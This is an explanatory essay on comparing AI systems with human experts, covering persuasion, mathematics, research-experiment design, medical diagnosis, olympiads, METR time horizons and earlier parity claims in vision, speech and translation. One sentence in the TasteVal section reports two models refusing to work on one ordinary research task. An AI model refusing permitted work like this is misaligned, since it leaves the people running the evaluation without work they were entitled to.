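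In a separate experiment, people who had talked to the AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. People who had talked to canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity gave about 7 pence more than the control group. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

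The study covers text conversations with strangers who were paid to take part. The AI beat these experts in text, its own medium, where canvassers who usually work face to face may lose much of their skill.

### Selecting from a model's proposals

Unsolved problems are the hardest version of this baseline. If nobody has solved a problem, the best living expert hasn't either, so researchers don't need to find that person.

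Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was one of the first systems to use a language model to improve on the best known human results. The model writes a short program that constructs a candidate solution, and a second program scores the result. FunSearch then adds the best programs to the model's prompt, asks for improved versions, and repeats this many times. Most proposals are useless, but the scores identify the few good ones. If a model has a one in a million chance of producing a good idea, a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

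FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each direction, with no three points on a line, and the aim is to find the largest one. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Researchers later applied the method to past problems from Hash Code, Google's programming competition. People wrote the main structure of each program, and FunSearch improved part of it. In several contests, the resulting programs would have beaten the top human teams.

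AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor from 2025, can rewrite whole programs. Its most widely reported result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard comparison was 49, from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. But Shmuel Winograd had described a method in 1968 that also needs 48 for ordinary numbers:

4³/2 + 4² = 32 + 16 = 48

Winograd's method relies on a × b being equal to b × a. That holds for numbers but not for tables of numbers, so one cannot use the method repeatedly on the blocks of a larger table, where most of the saving would come from. AlphaEvolve's method does work on blocks, so it was an advance among methods that can be used this way. But people had already found how to multiply two small tables of numbers with 48 multiplications more than fifty years earlier.

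Both systems work only on problems where a program can score candidate solutions. Most unsolved problems in mathematics require a general proof, and scores cannot guide the search for one in the same way.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 1,217 in August 2026, 652 of them unsolved. For the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially important and difficult. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

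A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers but had no internet access.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but the researchers did not count it because it went over budget. They had set the budget before OpenAI published Astra's prices, and at the actual prices this solution cost $405.

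They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run. The researchers also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, all of which failed. The total of five solved problems pools many attempts, so the score comparable with other models' is two of 68, or 3%.

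Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. People had found sets in which it was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be below any fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if n is large enough.

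Scores on this benchmark may understate what models can do, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem. An OpenAI model's solution took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean version had to derive a known result that the Lean library lacked.

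The count has risen quickly, and by 29 October 2026 people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark page that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's paper. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These solutions weren't obtained under the $300 budget, so they can't be compared directly with the 3%.

### What "unsolved" means

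Solving an open problem is impressive only to the extent that able people have already worked on it, since few people may have tried. Suppose that half the problems on a list are easy, with a 20% chance of success per serious attempt, and half are hard, with a 0.1% chance. After three attempts at every problem, 51% of the easy ones and nearly all the hard ones are still open, so about a third of the open problems are easy. After 50 attempts at each, almost no easy ones remain open.

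Bloom writes that AI's successes on Erdős problems often came on little-known questions that mathematicians had neglected before his website drew attention to them, and that the solutions were simple variations on familiar techniques. He names three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture, that were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. He chose the 68 problems partly because most of them have received a great deal of attention in recent decades.

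A problem listed as open may also have a solution that the person keeping the list has missed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom replied that his site marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had not known about. This was useful work, but mathematicians had already solved the problems.

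Even a proof that passes Lean's checks settles only the formal statement as it was written. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system attempted all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available and resolved nine. These came from seven problems, four of which the system unambiguously resolved. In one of the others, the answer depended on the meaning of "density". The system disproved one reading and proved another, and a third remains open.

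Finally, a list of open problems contains only problems that people have failed to solve. Suppose mathematicians have solved 900 of 1,000 problems, and a system can solve 500, with its successes unrelated to theirs. The system would solve about 50 of the 100 open problems, where the human score is zero, but it would be much weaker than the mathematicians overall.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has the opposite bias. Its contributors had already solved the problems but not published the solutions, so the human score is 100%. In the second round, expert referees gave at least one of four AI systems a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

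## Experts given the same time, tools and compute

A *matched expert* is an expert tested with the same time, tools, compute or money as the system. A person's score depends on these resources, though the other baselines treat it as a single number. With a budget b, the expert has an expected score h(b) and the system has an expected score s(b). If the two curves cross, the system is better on one side of the crossing and the expert is better on the other, so a claim that either is better is meaningful only for a stated budget.

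RE-Bench, a 2024 test of research engineering in AI by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, compared AI agents with human experts under time budgets of different lengths. The best agents scored roughly four times as high as the experts when given two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when given 32 hours. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from the Stanford AI Index.

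The ratio of the agents' score to the experts' fell from 4 at 2 hours to 0.5 at 32 hours, so the experts' score grew by a factor eight times as large as the agents' did. These two ratios don't determine when the scores were equal, but a rough guess is about 13 hours. This assumes that the ratio fell by the same proportion, about 40%, each of the four times that the time doubled.

The agents in that comparison are now two years old, so today's systems may not fall behind at 13 hours. But a person can still overtake a system that starts faster and stops improving sooner.

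### Research experiments on a fixed compute budget

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) held many more conditions equal. They wanted to measure research taste, which they define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* supplies the problem, so it tests only the design and interpretation of experiments. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data for a language model and modelling human preferences.

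The person or model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an AI chip), and reports the results. The coding agent is not told whether it is working for a person or a model. Each person or model gets 40 hours of computing on the chip and 120 hours of clock time, and the attempt ends when either runs out. They can run only one experiment at a time.

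The 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its baseline. Each of the 20 models had six attempts at each of the eight tasks, except that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused to work on one task and were tested on the other seven.

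### The compute multiplier

With two curves, one can fix the budget and compare the scores, or fix the score and compare the budgets. Jaffe and Sherburn do both. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, fixes the score:

compute multiplier = expert's compute to reach score x / model's compute to reach score x

Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so x is the lower of the two final scores. The side that finished lower is counted as using its whole compute budget, and the other side as using only the hours it took to first reach x. In the paper's example, the expert finishes at 1 after 40 hours. The model passes that score after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, so its compute multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If the model had instead finished at 0.6, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 10 hours, the multiplier would have been 10 / 40 = 0.25.

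The rule can turn a near tie into a large ratio. Suppose the expert reaches a score of 1 at hour 10 and never improves on it, while the model reaches 1.01 at hour 9. The expert's compute still counts as 40 hours, so the multiplier is about 4.4. If their results were swapped, it would be about 0.23. These multipliers cancel out if each side wins half of the close contests. If the model wins most of them, its average multiplier can be much larger than its lead in score.

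The performance multiplier compares final scores under a fixed budget, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the best expert's final score is 1. The paper's example model has a final score of 1.5, so its performance multiplier would be 1.5.

These are some of the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
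| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Only Opus 5.5 and a variant of Opus 5.0 have intervals entirely above 1, the best expert's level. The variant had to generate 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. The intervals for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and the ordinary Opus 5.0 include 1, so each of them might be no better than the best expert.

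Opus 5.5 needed about 43% of the experts' compute to match their score, but with the full budget its final score was only 14% higher. Further compute improves the score slowly late in a project, so a small lead in score can correspond to a large saving in compute.

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The performance multiplier shows no clear acceleration and has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. From GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about 85-fold and the performance multiplier about fivefold. A report could therefore describe progress as explosive or steady, depending on which multiplier it used.

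### How strong were the experts?

The baseline is harder to beat than a single expert would be because it takes the best of about three attempts per task, from 24 people across eight tasks, while each model's figure is the average of its six attempts. According to an appendix, the experts' compute at each score is the least that any of them needed to reach it, so different parts of the same curve can come from different people.

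Jaffe and Sherburn write that changing the skill of the human experts could change both the multipliers and the rate at which they grow. Their sensitivity analysis varies the budget, the reference models and the set of models in the trend, but not the experts' skill. Because the multiplier is a ratio, an expert who needed half as much compute at every score would roughly halve all the multipliers, and Opus 5.5 would fall from 2.30 to about 1.15. An expert 2.3 times as efficient as the current baseline would roughly tie with Opus 5.5. A weaker baseline would raise the multipliers proportionally.

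Nobody knows whether such an expert exists. The human attempts varied widely, which makes it more likely that other experts would have done better than the best of three. There were also only eight tasks, and the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them, so the choice of tasks could matter as much as the choice of people.

The experts were also new to the set-up. An automatic monitor rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague or too detailed about code. It rejected 5.6 proposals per attempt from the experts and 0.5 from Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between their first ten hours of compute and their last ten, so they were still learning how to describe an experiment. Rejected proposals used no compute, but they took up the experts' working time.

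### Would the curves cross again?

Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had stopped earlier. For any budget from 10 to 40 hours, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. They saw no clear evidence that a longer budget would have put the experts ahead.

Newer models make better use of a long time budget. After hour 30, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts improved on their chosen solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. The oldest models usually found one workable solution and then only adjusted its settings, which would explain why their progress levels off early and people can overtake them.

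People still handled some parts of the work better. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Neither side was especially inventive. Another model sorted the final solutions by novelty and found that none contained a component absent from the published literature.

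The tasks may favour the models because each has a quick, reliable score. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring information from four tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison was also no longer matched, because the experts had worked with the scoring information. They would presumably have done worse without it too, so the researchers treat 0.54 as a lower bound.

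### The same money

Given the same compute, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average and an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, about a thirtieth as much. These figures include pay of $119 an hour, computing and AI model use. The experts worked a median of 67 hours, so most of their cost was pay.

A comparison at equal cost would allow Opus 5.5 about 32 attempts for each expert attempt, or one attempt with far more reasoning. It is hard to predict how much either would help. The version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments cost 53% more than the ordinary version. It was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the interval for that ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no gain.

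Matching on money therefore favours the model, and the expert does better when compute is matched instead. The right choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. An AI company short of chips would care most about compute, while a customer paying for a result would care about total cost.

### Doctors without a search engine

Tools are harder to equalise than time or compute, because people rely on books and colleagues for some of their knowledge, while a model stores what it has learned from text internally. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft AI study, shows how much the comparison depends on access to tools.

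Researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system could then question the patient and order tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplied the answers and test results. If a test was not in the file, the model made up a plausible result, so that a missing result would not give away which tests mattered. Another model marked each diagnosis as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the true one.

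The 21 doctors worked in Britain or the United States and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. For example, one keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third objects to wasteful tests. In the strongest version, several such panels work in parallel and a final panel chooses among their answers.

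| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (average) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, strongest version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The cost covers visits and tests. The best doctor was right 41% of the time, less often than even GPT-4o. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the systems' scores in the table cover all 304. This does not explain the gap, since the systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of those 56 cases were also published after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain it either.

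Microsoft AI announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the success rate of its system, MAI-DxO, was "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The study behind this claim matched some resources. Both sides questioned the same simulated patient, and the cheaper version of MAI-DxO spent less on tests than the doctors did.

The comparison is less equal for the other tools. Margondai and colleagues object that the cases were selected for being extreme, that the doctors were generalists who could not search or consult a colleague, and that the company selling the technology ran the study. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Real doctors look things up and refer patients to specialists, and the test included no healthy patients, so the study could not measure false alarms. The ban on searching was reasonable because the original cases are online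 and a doctor could have found the answers.

Nori and colleagues argue that nobody could master the full range of these cases alone, and that their system combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. They ask whether to compare such a system with a single doctor or a whole hospital team. The average doctor's score would have to quadruple to match MAI-DxO's. Nobody has measured how much access to search, textbooks and specialists would raise that score, so the study supports only the claim that the system diagnoses hard cases far better than a generalist working from memory.

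Other researchers have included ordinary tools in the human baseline. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), 20 clinicians worked on 302 difficult published cases, with two clinicians for each. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either search engines and standard medical references alone or those resources plus a medical language model called AMIE. The clinicians with AMIE listed possible diagnoses more completely than the others. This comparison measures how much the model helps a doctor who already has the usual resources, which is closer to what a hospital would want to know.

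### When the expert's tools include AI

By 2026, many professionals use AI as one of their usual tools. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this raises the baseline on 220 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work. Each task had one finished product from an expert working alone and another from an expert who used AI. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted products about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. The assisted experts were also about 23% faster.

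A language model judged the comparisons in this study, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 that the researchers checked. This makes the exact ratio uncertain, but it probably affects the direction of the result less, because the same model judged both sets of comparisons.

If experts may use the system they are competing against, they can always tie with it by copying its answer, so in principle it could never win. But people do not always know when to trust it, and Margondai and colleagues note that people and AI working together often do worse than the stronger of the two alone. A comparison with AI-assisted experts is therefore partly a test of how well people judge a machine's answers. Researchers testing whether a system surpasses human ability have to keep AI out of the human baseline, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for the design of experiments. They have to allow AI when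 the question is whether the system can replace people in their current jobs.

### What an olympiad medal measures

Contests seem to avoid these problems because their rules set the same conditions for everyone. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each country enters six school students, who work alone with pen and paper. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42.

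Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. But according to Margondai and colleagues, experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, working from the ordinary wording within the time limit, and the olympiad's officials certified the score. The gain was worth one problem, but the second result was much more impressive because the conditions were much closer to the students'.

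OpenAI also reported 35 points in 2025. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, the company said its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. The threshold for gold that year was 35, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Of the 630 contestants, 67 won gold, and the other 563 scored lower than the Google and OpenAI systems. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which six contestants solved completely, according to Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

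The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, used that year's olympiad to explain why a single quantity cannot describe an AI tool's ability. He wrote that this ability varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help the tool receives and how people report the results. For example, changing any of the olympiad's rules would change what a medal means.

- Time. A student with three days for each problem would solve more of them than one with an hour and a half.
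- Help. A team leader could restate the problems in a form that suited the students, much as experts did for AlphaProof.
- Selection. Six teammates could all attempt the same problem and hand in only the best answer.

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* also argues that students, too, would probably score higher if they could use best-of-N selection. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said the organisation could not verify the AI companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether any person had helped.

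Even the same time limit constrains a machine less than a person. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a model side by side for the 4.5 hours a student gets and combines their work, the copies have done 4,500 hours of work, more than two years of a full-time job. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this problem by allowing one experiment at a time on one chip, and they point out that sequential and parallel computing are not interchangeable. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from earlier results, while more chips only allow more attempts in each round.

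The choice of problems also affected the 2025 scores. The olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, to show that the 2025 paper had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. A contestant who could solve every easy and medium problem but no hard ones would score 28 in a usual year and 35 in 2025.

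The students are also a selected group. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes that every country may send six students, whatever its size. Some students who don't make a large country's team could probably beat many who compete for a small one. The gold threshold is therefore a baseline for a particular set of teenagers under particular rules, and a comparison with AI can change the rules more easily than the set of students.

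### Human hours as a unit of measurement

METR uses human time in another way. It asks how long a task takes a skilled person, and then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half of the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and then fits a curve for each model. One can write the curve as

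P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

where P(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is its time horizon and k sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals H, the formula gives 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that METR runs each model about eight times on every task.

In January 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by newer models, at 320 minutes. This means that the model fails half of the tasks that take a person that long. If its odds of success were inversely proportional to task length (k = 1), it would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 80 minutes and on 20% of those that take about 21 hours. Margondai and colleagues, drawing on an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimate that the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time is roughly a quarter of its 50% horizon.

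The horizon uses human hours to measure how difficult the tasks are, so an error in those hours directly changes the model's result. It doesn't limit the model to the time a person took, so it is not a comparison under matched conditions.

METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks, according to a review of its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They received bonuses for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times.

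Leaving out people who fail a task makes the task look shorter. Suppose one person solves a task in two hours, another takes eight, and a third gives up. The task's length, calculated as the geometric mean of the successful times, is √(2 × 8), or four hours. If the third person would have finished in 32 hours with enough patience, the full figure would be the cube root of 2 × 8 × 32, or eight hours. For this reason, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's horizons are probably too low relative to its average human worker and should be read as comparisons with its better workers.

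For the longest tasks, most human times are estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which should take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The estimates matter most for the strongest models, because these models succeed on nearly all the shorter tasks and the longest ones determine where their success rates fall to 50%. If the true times were half the estimates, a horizon based mainly on these tasks would be about half as long.

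METR's revision illustrates how much the choice of tasks and times can matter. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the human time for 26 others. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to chance variation between runs. The interval for Opus 4.5 was still wide, from 170 to 729 minutes.

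### Human success rates

People fail long tasks too, and METR's time horizon does not account for this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes also measuring people's success rate at every task length. A model would reach human level when it was at least as reliable as people at every length. Until then, its horizon would be the task length at which its success-rate curve crosses theirs.

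This brings back the problem of crossing curves in a more delicate form, because two curves that fall at nearly the same rate can cross almost anywhere. To see this, take the logarithm of the odds of success, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Let x be the number of times one has to double one minute to get the length of the task, so that x = 10 means 1,024 minutes. With invented numbers, suppose the log-odds are

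model: 4 − 0.5x

people: 3 − 0.4x

The lines cross at x = 10, or about 17 hours, and the people's success rate on an eight-hour task is 36%. If the people's slope were 0.45 instead of 0.4, the lines would cross at x = 20, or about two years, and the success rate would be 27%. With a slope of 0.35, they would cross at about 100 minutes, and the success rate would be 47%. A nine-point drop in the people's success rate on an eight-hour task, from 36% to 27%, therefore moves the model's horizon from about 17 hours to about two years.

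Motivation alone could easily make a difference of that size. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant supposes that properly motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's workers on its longest tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon by this measure would then be only 35.9 minutes, far from human level. The date at which the trend reaches human level would move only from early to late 2026, because the models were improving so quickly.

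### The demonstrators' own conditions

The people who produced the training data also had limited time and tools, which affected their scores. Many online chess games give each player only a few minutes, so a rating from those games measures how well someone plays at that speed. The chess models described earlier beat their demonstrators' ratings mainly by avoiding occasional bad moves. Part of that advantage might disappear if the same players had an hour to think, since people blunder less often when they have time to check their moves. To find out, researchers would have to let the demonstrators play again with more time.

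In published writing, the demonstrator often had far more time than the model gets. Suppose a researcher spends 200 hours on a 5,000-word article, including several drafts and comments from colleagues. A model trained on articles like this writes one of the same length in two minutes, so the researcher had 6,000 times as long. If the model's article is nearly as good, the model falls slightly short of the researcher who had 200 hours, but it would easily beat the same researcher given two minutes, since hardly anybody can type even 300 words in that time.

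An imitator can therefore beat all its demonstrators under a short time limit without ever writing anything better than their published work, because it has trained on the results of their long effort and can quickly produce similar results. As with published proofs, the training data mostly lack the earlier drafts, so an imitator of finished work should start fast and gain little from extra time. This may partly explain why the agents of 2024 were so far ahead of the experts after two hours and behind them after 32. Training by trial and error on long tasks could teach a model to use the time better, and newer systems have had much more of that training, so their gains late in a long run may owe little to imitation.

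## Parity claims that changed when humans were measured again

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that AI systems had matched or surpassed people at recognising objects in photographs, transcribing telephone calls and translating news. All three claims referred to "humans" in general, but the researchers had compared their systems with particular people working under particular conditions. Other measurements of human performance gave different results.

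### Images: two annotators

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. A yearly contest used it to test how well programs could sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "cowboy boot" or a breed of dog. Programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then made five guesses for each of 100,000 others. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label. This measure allows for photographs that show several objects, but *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that it may also overstate how well programs perform, because a program gets full credit even if its first guess names a different object.

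In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) measured human performance with two annotators. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know that some categories existed, so both annotators practised first. They chose five categories per photograph from the full list, which showed 13 example pictures for each category, and averaged about one photograph a minute. GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 contest, classified the same photographs.

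| | Practice photographs | Test photographs | Human error | GoogLeNet's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Either annotator right | – | 204 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The last row is a pooled baseline for the photographs that both annotators labelled. So in 2014 GoogLeNet had already beaten the average of the two annotators, but not the better annotator or the pair combined.

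Practice probably explains much of the gap between the annotators. Almost half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category. The first annotator had practised on five times as many photographs, but 37% of that person's errors still involved telling apart similar animals, such as the more than 120 breeds of dog. Someone with more practice, or a dog breeder, might have done better.

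The following year, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) reported an error of 4.94% and described it as the first published case of a program surpassing humans on this test. The program's lead over the first annotator's 5.1% was 0.16 points, but a score from 1,500 photographs has a standard error of about 0.57 points, so the same person could easily have scored anywhere from 4% to 6% on another 1,500. The program combined six neural networks, and the best single network had an error of 5.71% on a separate set of photographs.

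The evidence therefore supports a tie between the program and the first annotator, and a clear win for the program over the second. The pair's pooled error of 2.4% was lower than the program's, but it is based on only five errors, too few to show that the pair was better. He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not mean machine vision had overtaken human vision in general. Their program failed on some photographs that people find easy, especially where context mattered.

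### Speech: ordinary work and careful work

The standard measure for transcription is the word error rate. It compares a transcript with a reference transcript:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the reference

For years, researchers cited a human error rate of 4% in transcribing telephone conversations. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced this figure to a "personal communication" with no published measurement behind it. They measured human performance themselves on two standard sets of recordings, each with about 21,500 words. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk freely.

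Xiong and colleagues wanted to measure the error rate of professional transcribers doing their everyday work. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week, so one week the researchers added the test recordings to the batch without comment. As usual, one transcriber typed each recording from scratch and a second corrected the result. The researchers' system had a slightly lower error rate than the transcribers on both test sets.

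Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM found the human error rates suspiciously high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they hired three transcribers with strong records on past projects and a fourth, senior transcriber to check their work. All four studied the guidelines for this kind of transcript. The first three listened to the recordings three or four times and took 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio. They also knew they were taking part in an experiment, according to *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021).

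| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's transcribers, after checking | 5.1%, 5.2%, 5.6% | 6.8%, 7.6%, 7.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's system made fewer errors than Microsoft's on both sets, so it beat Microsoft's transcribers by a wider margin than Microsoft's system had. But Saon and colleagues compared it with their own best transcriber and concluded that it had not reached human parity, which they called "a distant dream" on CallHome.

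Taking the best of three transcribers favours whoever was lucky. On Switchboard the differences are small enough for this to matter, and IBM's system beat one of the three. Luck does not explain the CallHome result, though, because even the weakest of IBM's transcribers had an error rate of 8.7% before anyone checked the work, compared with 11.3% for Microsoft's transcribers. Saon and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to missing words, since their best transcriber left out far fewer than Microsoft's did. Microsoft's transcribers may have skipped short words such as "I" and "it" because their usual customers do not need every word.

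The Switchboard recordings also gave the machines an advantage, because 36 of the 40 test speakers were in the training data. Saon and colleagues note that their system was very good at memorising individual speakers' speech patterns. On CallHome, where the style of conversation differed from most of the training data, the system fell much further behind humans.

Both human measurements are legitimate. Microsoft measured what a customer could expect from a commercial service, and IBM measured what selected professionals can do with care. Xiong and colleagues described their method clearly, but they put "human parity" in their title, which readers could easily take to mean parity with people at their best.

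The transcribers who produced the training data are a third group, and they matter more for the ceiling claim. Xiong and colleagues note that most of this data came from "quick transcriptions". Earlier researchers had found an error rate of 9.6% for quick transcriptions and 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful ones. The system's error rate on Switchboard was 5.8%, which suggests that it was more accurate than its average demonstrator, presumably through noise reduction, although the earlier rates came from different recordings. The same system could therefore be better than its demonstrators, level with working professionals and worse than careful ones.

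### Translation: sentences and documents

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between ratings of machine and human translations. This standard is easier to meet when ratings are few or inconsistent, because a real difference may then go undetected. Bilingual crowd workers rated the translations one sentence at a time.

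Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as judges. The judges preferred the human translations more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. Some errors can't be seen in a single sentence, such as giving the same company two different names in consecutive sentences.

Toral and colleagues, also in 2018, found that part of the Chinese test text had itself been translated from English, which tends to make text simpler. When they counted only text originally written in Chinese, the evidence no longer supported parity. They also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

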